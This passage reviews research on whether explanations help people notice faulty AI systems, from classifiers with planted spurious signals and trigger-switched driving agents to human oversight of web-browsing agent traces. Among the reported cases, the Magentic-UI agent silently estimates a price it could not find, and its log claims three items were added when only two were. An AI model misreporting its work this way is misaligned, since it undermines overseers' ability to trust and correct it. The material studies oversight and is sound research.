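Someone can understand an agent's strategy without noticing that it is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested fault detection directly in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but with image classifiers rather than agents. They imagined an engineer about to deploy a network that diagnoses arthritis from X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

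To create such networks, the researchers added a signal to one class of training images. In one case, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other signals were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They then checked that each network had taken the bait by adding the signal to images that the network had put in a different class:

spurious score = P(network chooses the tagged class after the signal is added)

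They called a network spurious if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. The score comes from an intervention, so the researchers knew what the networks relied on and could use three measures to see whether the explanations revealed it:

| Measure | What it compares | What high similarity means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | The spurious network's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal explanation that marks only the signal | The explanation reveals the signal to someone who knows to test for it |
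| Cause for concern | The two networks' explanations of images without the signal | The spurious network looks normal, so nobody gets a warning |
| False alarm | The two networks' explanations of images with the signal | The normal network looks as if it relies on the signal |

The researchers scored the visual similarity of saliency maps on a scale where 1 means identical. On the hand X-rays with tags, gradient maps scored 0.65, 0.37 and 0.51 on the three measures. Guided backpropagation, whose maps resemble an edge detector's, scored 0.81, 0.75 and 0.68. This method marked the tag most clearly when the network relied on the tag, but it was also the most likely to raise a false alarm.

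The gradient method's 0.37 counts as weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the maps of the two networks did differ. This would be little help to the engineer, because she has no normal copy of the network to compare with and could not tell from a difference what to look for. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

The study also covered concept activation and training-point ranking. Concept activation measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept the user defines. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone thought to test for them, but missed the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than saliency maps. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It helped only when the user already suspected a signal and chose an image containing it.

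The researchers then gave these explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and did not tell the other. These are the median ratings:

| Shown with the predictions | Normal network, not warned | Spurious network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Spurious network, warned |
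|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation method helped people who had not been warned about the spurious signal. When people had been warned, only concept activation led them to reject the network that relied on the signal, and only if the signal was visible.

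Explanations did have some effect on people who got no warning. Their median rating of the spurious network was 3 with any explanation and 4 without one, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so it would hardly stop a company from using the network. People who saw training-point rankings also gave the normal network a 3, which suggests the rankings made them doubtful in general.

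People may rely on the predictions more than on the explanation. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. They rejected a network trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. When a network relied on the background of the picture, most people said that the saliency map did not highlight what they expected, but the median ratings were 2 or 3, and some people still recommended the network. The triage agent would be even harder to catch this way, because its decisions about the patients on record all look right.

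### Studies in which people found the fault

Explanations helped much more in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). The agent in this study made coffee in a small simulated world, following fictional recipes. The researchers trained it in a world that never changed, then altered something so that it failed or wasted time. Seventy people watched recordings of the agent and tried to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

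All participants saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to do the right thing. The other 33 saw no generated pictures.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86.5% | 33.3% |
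| Blocked an object it needed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an object it needed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The pictures more than doubled the overall success rate without taking people any longer. However, the pictures suited the task unusually well. Singh and colleagues deliberately made the agent brittle, so it expected to see the unchanged world from its training. Participants could compare that with the actual world and spot the difference. An agent trained in many different worlds would have no single expected picture. The people with pictures also reported more trust in the system, although they had just watched the agent go wrong four times.

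Another approach lets people ask their own questions. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) presents a search tool for recordings of a simulated car on a motorway. A user describes the start and end of a scene with drop-down menus and can add a condition, such as a change of lane. The tool then plays matching clips. In a test of 40 people with no background in AI, about 90 per cent correctly answered four of the six questions about how to use the tool.

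The researchers then made faulty drivers by joining two agents. The first drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in a particular lane beside another car, and then the second took over. Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI tried to find the triggers. Eight used the search tool, and five watched clips that a program had selected as important.

All eight people with the search tool picked the right trigger from a list of four. In a harder task, the researchers told people that the car sometimes tried to hit others and asked them to propose and test a trigger. Six of the eight changed their minds after searching, and four of them ended up closer to the truth. Only one of the five people with selected clips changed her mind, and she did worse. The groups were tiny and a researcher sat with every participant, so these results are suggestive at best. But they fit the general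 argument for interventions, because the search tool let people look for evidence against their own guesses.

The tool can find only situations the agent has already encountered. A nurse who searched the triage records for a severe patient without insurance would get no results, but she would at least learn that nobody knew what the agent would do with such a patient.

An explanation can also show people what a robot has failed to learn. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people taught a robot arm to carry a mug by moving the arm by hand. If they always keep the mug upright but carry it past a laptop at varying distances, the demonstrations don't show whether they don't care about the laptop or weren't thinking about it. The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and asks people for new demonstrations in which they pay attention to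 those features.

Twelve people gave new demonstrations to a real robot, which asked for them in three conditions: without guidance, after showing what it had learned so far, or after naming the feature it was uncertain about. On a normalised scale, the quality of what it learned changed by −0.018, −0.016 and +0.021 respectively. Watching the robot's flawed behaviour was no more useful than having no guidance, but a single sentence naming the feature helped a little. The researchers ensured that this sentence always named the right feature; a robot that asked about the wrong one would waste its teacher's effort. They also changed how the robot learned, so that it treated the new demonstrations as especially informative about the named feature.

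In the coffee and motorway studies, participants knew from the start that something was wrong, so they had to find the fault but didn't have to suspect one first. In this respect they were more like the warned group in the classifier study than like a nurse on an ordinary shift.

### When checking is worth the effort

People often accept an AI's answer when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. Explanations usually fail to prevent this and sometimes make it worse, perhaps because merely seeing one increases trust. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of each option against its benefits. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, which takes no effort.

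Suppose an analyst would lose 100 minutes by accepting a wrong report, and believes that one report in ten is wrong. She then expects to lose 10 minutes on average for each report she accepts unchecked. If redoing the report takes 30 minutes and checking the explanation takes 25, she is better off accepting the report unchecked. If a clearer explanation takes only 5 minutes to check, and checking reliably exposes errors, she should check it.

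In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation was about as much work as reading the passage. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore varied the effort in five experiments with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers when the maze was harder, but not when it was easy. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to understand and when they earned more for being right.

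Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which such measures made people less likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to judge explanations by how satisfied people are with them.

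In a maze, checking the explanation can settle whether the AI's answer is right, even if the explanation doesn't show how the AI found that answer. A nurse can check the triage agent's choice by examining the patient, but she will usually find that the choice was right, so these checks would not expose the agent's reliance on insurance. Changing the insurance field and running the agent again would expose it, and this could take only seconds if the hospital's software allowed it.

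### People overseeing language-model agents

Language-model agents that write code or use a web browser usually produce a trace, a running record of their actions and stated reasons. Few people read a full trace because it can take so long. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents and using rules of thumb. It also cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use computers, in which the method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than how well they could correct them.

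Better displays seem to help developers locate errors in code. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people examined ten recorded sessions of a coding agent, either as ordinary logs or in a visual display, and reportedly found errors faster and more accurately with the display. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) reports that people did better with structured explanations of an agent's failures than with raw traces or a general-purpose language model's explanations. But someone who reads an explanation of a failure already knows that the agent failed, so this second result doesn't show whether explanations help people notice failures.

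In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who did not know whether the agent had failed. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. In the first of three studies, each with 12 employees of a technology company, participants asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the agent had added only two.

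The second study compared three summaries of the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the paragraph and 65 per cent with the list. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But an agent can carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the execution.

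For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
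| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small rise in accuracy came from participants rejecting no right answers with the new interface, compared with two with the ordinary trace. They did not catch more errors, since the paper's figures imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers in each condition. With so few participants, the true effect could be larger or smaller. Many also used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new interface's benefit.

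Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rise in misplaced confidence was partly due to the interface's green ticks. A tick appeared beside each requirement that the trace listed as met, even if the agent had not met it. One participant said the ticks made the system seem 100 per cent confident. Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.
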